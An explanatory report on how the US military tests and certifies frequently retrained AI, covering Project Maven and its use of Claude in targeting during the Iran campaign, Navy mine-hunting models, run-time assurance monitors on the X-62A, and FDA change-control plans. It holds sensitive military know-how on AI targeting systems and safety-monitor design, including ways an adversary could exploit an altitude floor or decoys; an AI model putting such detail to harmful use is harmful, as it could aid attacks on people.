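The Department of Defense manual calls for maximum use of all relevant data, including contractor and developmental tests, so testers need not fly 299 new trials for every release. They could record the sensor data from the first 299 trials and replay them through each new model. If the new model's output matches the old one's throughout a trial, and nothing else in the system has changed, that trial's result should still hold. Crews then repeat only the trials in which the output differed. If they repeat about 30 trials for each later release, the yearly total falls to 299 + 51 × 30 = 1,829.

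The developers must not train on those recordings, although they will want to because realistic data are scarce. The recordings must also still resemble the missions crews now fly. If the drone's route depends on what the model reports, one early difference in those reports can make the rest of a recording useless.

Testers could instead give earlier trials less weight. If they count each trial of the previous release as 0.8 of a trial of the new one, 299 old trials count as about 239, and 60 new ones bring the total back to 299. The weight shrinks again with every release, so a trial from two releases ago counts as 0.64.

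| Weight given to the previous release's evidence | New trials for each later release | Trials in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 15,548 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 7,949 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 3,359 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 1,064 |

The totals assume no failures all year, and they depend heavily on a weight that someone has to choose. With a weight of 0.95, each release gets only 15 trials of its own, which alone would support a claim of about 82% reliability. Any higher claim depends on the new model behaving like its predecessors. Low churn on stored images is some evidence that it does, but in the retraining experiments, models that agreed on familiar inputs sometimes behaved very differently on unfamiliar ones. A program could reasonably use a high weight after adding a small amount of data and a weight of zero when developers change the model's design or the drone gets a new camera.

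Simulation can replace many of the remaining flights. The manual allows it as a complement to live data, once officials have checked that the simulator represents the system and its surroundings well enough. Simulation is also the only sensible way to test the system in some dangerous conditions. If testers fly 30 live trials for each release and run the other 269 in a simulator, they need 1,560 flights a year. But 30 flights without a failure support a claim of only about 90% reliability, so raising that claim to 99% depends entirely on the simulator.

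Testers can check a simulator by running the same missions in it and in the air. To show with 95% confidence that the two outcomes agree at least 99% of the time, they need 299 matched pairs with no disagreement, which takes as many flights as testing one release. The simulator could still quickly save more flights than that if it stays valid for later releases. Getting a simulator accredited can take a long time, as it did in the F-35 program.

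Retraining can also make a simulator unreliable, even if it was accurate enough for the previous model. If the March model recognised tanks mainly by their outline, a simulator with crude surface textures might have reproduced its mistakes well. If the April model relies more on texture, the same simulator could make it look much better or much worse than it is. Testers would have to repeat at least some of the matched flights to check whether the simulator still works for the new model.

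## Project Maven and the Navy's mine-hunting drones: retraining target recognition in use

The Pentagon began retraining target-recognition models in the field seven years before its operational test office issued a manual for testing them. Project Maven was the first to do so, retraining models that identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The Navy later built a permanent pipeline for updating the models that its underwater drones use to find mines. Officials and contractors have often described how fast they can update these models but have said very little about how they test the updates.

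### Six new versions in about a week

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work launched Maven in April 2017, when drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's first task, according to Air University, was to build computer-vision algorithms to help with the video.

The team first deployed the model that December, on footage from a small surveillance drone called ScanEagle. The model identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and six refinements, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but the new location looked different. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, gave scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals as examples of differences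 that can cause a model to make mistakes.

Col. Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, gave a slightly different account in 2018. According to Defense Daily, he recalled about six retrainings in five days and placed the first deployment in Africa Command. Government Executive had placed it in the Middle East, but both accounts probably refer to the same deployment. The fielded software had a "Train AI" button that let staff retrain it when conditions changed.

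This is a strong case for fast retraining. The error rate halved in about a week, and keeping the tested version would have left analysts with the worse model. The risk was also low because analysts were still watching the video and correcting the labels.

But each version lasted little more than a day, so no separate test organization could have reported on one before the next replaced it. The two accuracy figures came from the project itself, with no explanation of how the team measured them. If the team tested the model on scenes like those it had just added to the training data, the 80% accuracy may not have held even in nearby areas. It is also unclear whether the sixth version still did as well on the original footage as the first version had.

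### Accuracy in other places

Later figures suggest that terrain remained a serious problem. According to Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, as reported in the review *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

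These figures are not a reliable guide to Maven's accuracy today, because vision models have improved a lot and the Pentagon does not seem to have published newer results. A commander also most needs to know how often the model misses a real target and how often it labels something harmless as one, and a single percentage gives neither rate.

### Who tests a new Maven model

*GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), dates the handover of Maven's imagery work to January 2023. NGA, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has since produced vision models for the program.

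In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) began a pilot to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence. Its examiners assess how a program develops and tests its models, according to the agency's *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024). This approach is close to pipeline-based assurance. By 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put vision models through a 90-day validation process, and accredited firms could gain an advantage in bidding for contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

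Ninety days is quick for a government accreditation, but at the pace of Maven's first deployment, a team would produce nearly 70 versions in that time. The scheme can work for a frequently retrained model only if the accreditation carries over to later versions. It is unclear from NGA's public descriptions whether it does, or how large a change to the model would invalidate the accreditation.

The Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) was responsible for building trust through testing and monitoring, officials told auditors for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. GAO found that the office lacked some of the workforce it needed for responsible AI. Neither the division's remit nor NGA's pilot is a public rule requiring someone outside the development team to test each new Maven model before analysts use it.

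### Maven Smart System in the Iran campaign

People often use "Maven" to mean either the vision models, which find objects in images, or Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. Staff use the system to see the models' detections on a map, combine them with other intelligence, choose a weapon and order a strike. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, assuming that users were still doubling every six months, as Palantir had claimed. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a permanent program with its own place in the budget and moved all oversight of it to the CDAO.

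The system also includes Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model that lets staff question the data in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson put the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Central Command used Claude through Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared some of the targets beforehand. US forces made about 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

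Some evidence about the system existed before the war. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the 18th Airborne Corps and technology companies had developed it together through exercises. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 2023–24 exercises matched the performance of one that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because soldiers were doing their own jobs, the exercises provided some of the evidence an operational test would. But the published result concerns speed and staffing, and the system has changed a great deal since then.

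No public test report seems to cover the version that Central Command used in the war. It isn't known how often its vision models mislabelled objects in Iranian terrain, whether developers retrained them for that terrain, or whether anyone independent tested Claude's ranking of targets. The operational test office's manual could not have filled the gap because it does not apply to generative AI. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Testing may well have taken place in secret, and the Pentagon has good reasons to hide failure rates from Iran. It could still disclose who tested the system, and when, without helping an enemy much.

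On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor, citing media reports, described the building as a former part of a military complex. Public reporting has not established what part, if any, Maven or Claude played. If the cause was an outdated record of the building's use, a more accurate vision model would not have prevented the strike, but a test of the whole system might have shown how staff handled old records at the campaign's pace.

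The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous, because people validate the labels. Manson is more worried, and told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Both could be right, depending on how much time analysts have. An analyst with ten minutes for each detection is a much better safeguard against a bad model than one with ten seconds, and the Pentagon has not published how long analysts had.

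The language model will also change. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Replacing it with another company's model changes the system much more than retraining does, so any evidence staff gathered about Claude in Iran would apply only weakly to its successor. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also calls for deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release.

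### Mine-hunting models: from six months to six days

An underwater drone surveys the seabed with sonar, and a recognition model separates possible mines from fish traps, rocks and debris. The type of seabed affects the model's performance, much as jungle and desert affected the performance of Maven's model. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, states that performance falls in cluttered coastal waters.

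In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit started Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) to keep these models up to date. Five software companies supplied the pipeline. Other organizations, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, developed the recognition models, according to Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*.

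Before AMMO, retraining a model for new threats took 12 months and getting it onto the drones took six months. Each now takes six days, according to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. Domino is the main contractor and gave a figure of two weeks in a June 2024 press release carried by Satellite Evolution, so the exact number may not be reliable. But Maj. Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, told Bloomberg in 2024 that deployment time had fallen from six months to less than a week.

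Much of the old delay came from installing software updates rather than testing them. They had to wait for hardware maintenance, and crews had to take the drones out of the sea to install them. Crews can now send a new model by remote link when a drone surfaces. Removing that wait does not reduce safety, and the Navy could use the time saved for more tests.

The best publicly documented full cycle of retraining took place during a naval exercise in autumn 2023. The drones collected sensor data, developers trained new models against a wider range of threats, and operators received the updated models. Alex Campbell, the unit's Navy lead, told Bloomberg that AI had halved the time needed to search for mines. Missions used ten fewer sailors and ended two days sooner.

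It is much less clear how the Navy checked a new model before it went to sea. Navy slides by Chen (2025) include performance validation in the workflow, along with model lineage (a record of where each version came from). The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* also lists validation among the pipeline's purposes. But the public descriptions do not give a minimum detection rate or a limit on false alarms, or name the official who approves a release. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force used the models, said the Navy could update them while "remaining confident in their performance". This may be true, but his statement includes no evidence that an outsider could check.

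The pipeline also compresses each model to fit the drone's small computer, with "minimal accuracy loss" according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO*. The operational test office's manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression, so they need to test the compressed version, preferably on the type of computer the drone carries.

AMMO's results led to production with the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific and a $16.5 million award in 2025 that extended the work beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026, with Iranian mines threatening shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. In an interview with Stone (2026) in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, gave the hypothetical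 example of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic, which he said could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. The Navy has not published results from the strait.

Still, the old timetable is hard to defend. Waiting a year for a better model while mines held up oil shipments would have done serious harm. The Navy could reasonably have accepted a lightly tested update as long as crews knew how lightly it had been tested and kept other ways of finding mines.

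### How a team decides that a model needs retraining

The decision to retrain is sometimes obvious, such as when intelligence officers identify a new mine or a unit moves to another sea. In other cases, the team has to notice that a model is getting worse, which is the purpose of drift detection.

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar et al., 2024) separates two kinds of drift. In data drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, as when a drone moves from sand to rock and its sonar images look different. In concept drift, the distribution of correct labels for a given input, P(y | X), changes, so the same kind of image needs a different label. For example, an enemy might start hiding mines inside ordinary fish traps, or a barracks might become a school that looks the same from above.

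Monitoring without labels can catch data drift, but it cannot reliably detect concept drift if the images look the same. According to Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, AMMO's monitoring included alerts about inconsistent images, comparisons with training data and maps that group similar images. These tools are well suited to detecting a new seabed, but they would probably miss the fish traps.

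Finding that second problem requires people to label some recent images. Suppose the vehicle model from earlier was 92% accurate when tested, and the team wants an 80% chance of noticing that accuracy has fallen to a lower value p₁. With p₀ = 0.92, the number of randomly chosen images to label at each check is approximately

n = [(z × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where z is 1.645 if the team accepts a false alarm in one check out of 20, and 3.09 if it accepts one in 1,000.

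| Accuracy has fallen to | Labels per check, 1 false alarm in 20 | Labels per check, 1 false alarm in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 114 | 265 |
| 90% | 1,221 | 2,975 |

With weekly checks, the looser setting produces two or three false alarms a year and the stricter one about one in 19 years. The stricter setting seems well worth the extra labels when the aim is to detect a large fall in accuracy. A false alarm wastes labour and can lead the team to retrain a model that was working, which can introduce negative flips. Detecting a small fall takes many labels at either setting, and a program short of analysts may have to tolerate small falls.

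Researchers have tried to reduce the labelling. Pham and colleagues found that a leading method needed labels for 5% of the data on average and sometimes for all of it. Their own method, CDSeer, groups recent inputs by similarity, and experts label a few from each group. CDSeer applies those labels to similar inputs and uses them to train a second model, the inspector. If the inspector's predictions start to differ more often from the deployed model's, CDSeer raises an alarm.

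On one industrial data set from the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer used 99% fewer labels than the leading method and improved precision, the share of alarms that are real, by 57.1%. But it compares images pixel by pixel and works directly only on images up to 28 by 28 pixels, so the Navy would have to adapt it for sonar and test it again.

### Labels, rejection and bad updates

Maven has far more labelling capacity than AMMO, the Navy's mine-hunting project. In 2024 NGA planned a $700 million data-labelling program, Breaking Defense reported, and analysts' corrections supply further examples. Labelling a sonar contact takes rarer skills, and sometimes a diver or another drone has to inspect the object to confirm what it is. AMMO's sailors review images that the drones send, but its public descriptions do not identify who produces the training labels. If the Navy uses the same sailors'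 judgements to train and score the next model, that model can repeat their mistakes and still score well.

The people best placed to notice a bad model may have little power to reject it. A Maven analyst can correct a wrong label, and a sailor can dismiss a fish trap that the model marked as a mine, but the same model still processes the next image. To withdraw the model, someone has to collect these corrections, decide that they show the model has failed, and reinstall an earlier version. Presumably NGA could withhold accreditation from a Maven model and the Navy's program office could refuse a mine-hunting one, but neither has published a rule requiring this at a particular error rate.

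False alarms are much easier to notice than missed targets. If an update makes the model flag every rock, users will notice within hours. But if sailors look only at images that the model has flagged, they will never see a mine it missed, and the first sign of trouble could be a damaged ship. Sailors can also review a random sample of the unflagged images, but they would need to check many of them. If one in 1,000 contains a missed mine, they must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

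The Navy could find out sooner whether an update works by laying dummy mines on a stretch of seabed and sending a drone with each new model over them before a mission. Twenty different passes without a miss would support a claim of only about 86% detection, but the test would expose a badly broken update. A similar check for Maven would need recent images of the country in question and someone who knew what each building was being used for.

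## The X-62A test aircraft: updating a neural network pilot between flights

In December 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, flew machine-learning pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and sometimes had an updated version in the air within hours. A bad update to a model that flies a fighter can cause a crash within seconds, whereas a bad update to a mine-hunting model produces wrong labels, which a sailor may catch. The fast updates were possible because separate software, which stayed the same, took control from the model whenever the jet came close to a limit.

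### Twenty-one flights

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and a 2022 upgrade allowed agents (programs that choose their own actions) to fly it.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program began in 2019 with simulated dogfights (close-range air battles). In August 2020, the agent that won a competition beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The program then skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents.

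The first campaign had 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. DARPA shared the campaign with an Air Force Research Laboratory program whose agents fought at longer range. All the opponents were simulated.

DARPA's program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to an official update reported by DefenseScoop (2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights, according to the Air Force release *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That averages about 4,800 lines per flight. The release doesn't give separate counts for the agents and the software that connected them to the controls. Line counts also exclude retraining, which changes a network's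 weights rather than its code.

In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. According to The Debrief, the school's commandant said the agents had broken none of the training rules that protect pilots.

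### From simulation to the aircraft

Developers trained the agents in simulation, then loaded them onto the jet. Each flight included several tests with different starting positions and simulated opponents. The program's manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, told DARPA that the flights had no major problems but differed somewhat from the simulations. The developers could use the flight data to correct the agents.

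Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes. An official said in the Edwards Air Force Base release that the laboratory's team could update an agent and fly it again within hours because of how the jet's safety system was designed. The release doesn't give the size of these updates, so some may have been changes to settings rather than newly trained networks. A new type of agent took longer. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, reports that a team took six months to train a new kind of network and get it flying the jet.

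### How much the flights prove

These flights are good evidence that the Air Force can safely test agents that change between flights, but much weaker evidence of how the agents would perform in combat. Hefron declined to say who had won the dogfights and told reporters that the aim was to show a safe way of testing agents, according to Defense One (2024).

Twenty-one flights is also a small sample. Even if every flight had used the same agent and none had gone wrong, the agent's true failure rate could have been as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/21)). The flights used several agents and many updates, so the evidence for any one version is weaker.

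The safety pilots never had to use their switch in the dogfights, but that doesn't show the agents flew safely on their own. The jet can also disengage an agent automatically, and the Air Force release doesn't report how often that happened. An agent that needed many automatic disengagements would be safe to test on this aircraft but unfit to fly one without a pilot.

The X-62A's test conditions were easier than war. According to the test pilot's 2025 paper, the tests lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions beyond air combat. The Air Force has since partly addressed the lack of sensors. In April 2026 agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets, as Kohler reported in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts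 AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call the X-62A's approach run-time assurance. A common version is the Simplex architecture, which, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. On an aircraft it works like this:

1. The unverified controller, here the neural network, proposes a command such as a roll or a dive.
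2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and works out whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits after that command.
3. If it could, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the monitor switches control to the backup, which flies a simple manoeuvre such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
5. Once the aircraft is safe, the monitor can return control to the network or give it to a person.

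On the X-62A, engineers call such a switch a safety trip. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the agent, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot, according to The Air Current. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the jet for AI in 2022. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test had carried no more risk than ordinary F-16 flying.

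### A minimum-altitude limit

If the network must never take the jet below 18,700 feet, for example, the monitor has to act above that height, because a diving aircraft keeps falling while it pulls up. The monitor therefore has to calculate how much height the backup needs to pull up.

Let V be the speed, γ the dive angle, t the delay before the pull-up begins, n the pull-up force in multiples of gravity and g the acceleration due to gravity. Ignoring changes in speed, a cautious estimate is:

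height lost = V × t × sin γ + V²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

The first term covers the delay and the second covers the curve of the pull-up. At 800 feet per second (about 545 miles per hour), with a one-second delay and a 4 g pull-up, the results are:

| Dive angle | Height lost in recovery | Altitude at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 240 ft | 18,940 ft |
| 30° | 1,290 ft | 19,990 ft |
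| 60° | 4,010 ft | 22,710 ft |

If the network dives at 30°, the monitor leaves it in control at 21,000 feet and takes over at about 20,000. A real monitor would also have to allow for wind, sensor errors, and the network steepening the dive during the delay.

The floor in this example comes from a real test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe run-time assurance software that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, doesn't switch abruptly. It predicts how close the backup manoeuvre would bring the aircraft to a limit, calls that margin h, and mixes two commands:

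command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the software steps in. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would supply less than 1% of the command at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

A pilot deliberately tried to fly below the 18,700-foot floor and above the 22,700-foot ceiling, and Guardrails prevented both. It completed all 14 test points in five flights, although the jet bobbed up and down near the altitude limits and briefly exceeded its g limits by a fraction of a g. Singletary runs a company that is turning such methods into products, but the paper reports these flaws.

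Guardrails supervised a human in those flights, so they don't show how well it would supervise a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related system with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Why one certificate can cover many agents

The takeover altitude depends on the aircraft's motion and what the backup can do, so it stays the same when developers retrain the network. The table above contains no information about the network.

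The aircraft starts in a condition from which the backup can recover. At every step of the flight, the monitor allows a command only if the backup could still recover afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible. The aircraft therefore never enters a condition from which the backup cannot recover, however bad the network's commands are. Singletary and colleagues prove a version of this for any controller whose commands don't jump abruptly when the aircraft's state changes slightly.

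Run-time assurance is far better suited to frequent updates than pipeline-based assurance, because it allows for a very poor new model instead of depending on the process to produce acceptable ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes run-time assurance as a "wrapper" that works with any algorithm that fits its interface.

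The wrapper still needs its own frozen baseline, which consists of the monitor, the backup, the sensors they rely on and the aircraft. With heavier weapons, the jet may need more height to pull up, so the old takeover altitudes may be wrong. The proof in Guardrails applies to an aircraft simplified to a single point flying without wind, and such simplifications caused the real jet's overshoots. The Department of Defense guidebook also warns that it is a significant challenge to define the safety boundary and check it in real time.

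### What the monitor cannot judge

An agent can stay above the altitude floor, obey every g limit and still lose the fight. For example, a retrained agent might turn the wrong way against a new enemy missile, and checks on altitude and speed would not detect the mistake.

Some researchers are trying to extend monitors to cover the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier systems mainly protect the vehicle, for instance by preventing collisions. Its framework checks whether a command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A military version could stop an aircraft from firing outside an approved zone, which would limit the harm from a bad agent.

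An altimeter gives the monitor a simple, independent measurement of height, but no comparable instrument can show whether a vehicle inside that zone is a tank or an ambulance, or whether it belongs to the enemy. To check targets, the monitor would need its own recognition model, which would need testing and retraining like the first one.

The backup can also be a bad choice in combat. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup doesn't have to do everything the advanced controller can. This makes it simple enough to verify, but a jet that levels its wings during a dogfight is an easy target. An enemy who knew about the altitude floor could also escape by diving below it. The people setting the limits have to weigh the risk of a crash against the risk of being shot down, and testers can judge that balance only by flying the whole system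 against a realistic opponent.

The Department of Defense guidebook's task-based certification could cover part of what the monitor leaves out. Testers approve a system for one task at a time, much as human pilots earn qualifications. After an update, an agent might keep its approval to fly home alone but need new approval for intercepts.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is keeping a similar separation as it buys Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones. It has a separate competition for the mission autonomy, the software that decides how to carry out a task. Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, report that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace remained in that competition, while Novelly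 (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, counts six other companies.

This arrangement should let the Air Force replace the mission software often, or change its supplier, without recertifying the basic flight controls each time. It depends on reliable flight controls, and the most informative public test result so far is a failure in those controls.

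On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) reports that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), company president David Alexander said that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, while the new one, designed for hard manoeuvring, had flown about 43. The new autopilot also contains the protections that keep commands within safe limits, so the fault was in the layer meant to make frequent changes to the mission software safe.

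The Air Force resumed flights on 21 May after technical authorities endorsed a software fix, and it awarded the production contracts less than four weeks later. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said the response justified its decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. This is a reasonable defence of crashing a prototype with nobody aboard, but a less convincing reason to trust the corrected autopilot, which will need many more flights before it resembles the X-62A's decades-old safety system.

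In November 2026, Shield AI's mission software flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation and carried out long-range air combat tactics (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). A YFQ-42A then fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). The Air Force does not seem to have published how often the mission software made bad decisions in these tests. If a supplier trains its software by reinforcement learning, the Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI won't apply to it either.

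### Models that keep learning after deployment

As far as public accounts show, the X-62A's agents did not learn during flights. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) tested one way of assuring models that keep learning after deployment. The Navy hopes to use such a system to track aircraft on carrier decks automatically.

The system keeps two sets of weights for each network, one in reserve and one that continues to learn. The learning set replaces the reserve set only if it meets safety and performance standards and the reserve set is failing or doing worse. The system can also require a person's approval. A monitor retests the networks on stored examples to check that they haven't lost earlier skills, and it can trigger retraining or shut the system down. In effect, continuous learning becomes a series of frozen versions, each tested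 automatically before release.

The team tried it on small images of handwritten digits that it gradually rotated. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees scored 100% on those turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining kept the system accurate well beyond its original range when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. The paper's stated speeds for the two trials overlap, so it's hard to tell how fast the rotation can change before retraining stops helping.

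Live images have no labels, so the system uses the networks' confidence as a substitute for accuracy and learns from their most confident answers. Confidence fell along with accuracy in the experiments, but training a network on confident wrong answers could reinforce its mistakes. An enemy could suddenly cause such mistakes by introducing a new decoy.

Goodman and colleagues designed a "Certifier" to predict whether the system would keep meeting its requirements, but left testing it for future work. Their experiments therefore support monitoring and slow adaptation but don't yet provide a way to certify a model that learns in service.

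## Medical devices and civil aviation: approving model changes in advance

Civil regulators also have to decide whether an approval still holds after a manufacturer retrains a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission if each new version passes the tests in the plan. Aviation regulators are still writing their rules and have started with models that stay fixed after approval.

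The medical scheme is a compromise between certifying every model and certifying the pipeline that produces them. FDA examines the process once, but each model still has to pass a test. This is the closest working precedent for a military program that retrains often, although medical devices don't face an adversary trying to fool them.

### What a change plan contains

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which can include retraining. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

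- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. FDA wants a short list of specific changes that someone can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and what happens when several changes add up.

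Some of the details address problems that military testers also face. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so a series of small losses in performance should show up in the comparison with the original. Developers must not see the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. A manufacturer that wants to reuse a test set has to explain how it will stop its developers from learning too much about it. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version.

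If a new version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. However, the manufacturer may test it again if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This exception is reasonable if a server crashed during the test, but a company under pressure to release could interpret it too broadly.

The manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the results in its own records, so FDA does not review each update before it reaches patients. But if the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

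### What still needs a new submission

FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that does both without another FDA review.

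In another version of the example, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. That could be very valuable to doctors, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The manufacturer therefore needs a new submission before claiming that the model can do this. A manufacturer also generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself or to make a listed change without following the protocol.

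The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves automatically, but it considers them more complex and suggests limiting what they may change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted model replacement.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption. A provider can avoid a new assessment for changes that it defined at the first assessment. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

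### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents described all the recommended elements for 72% of the plans. Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible missed opportunity but did not identify the cause.

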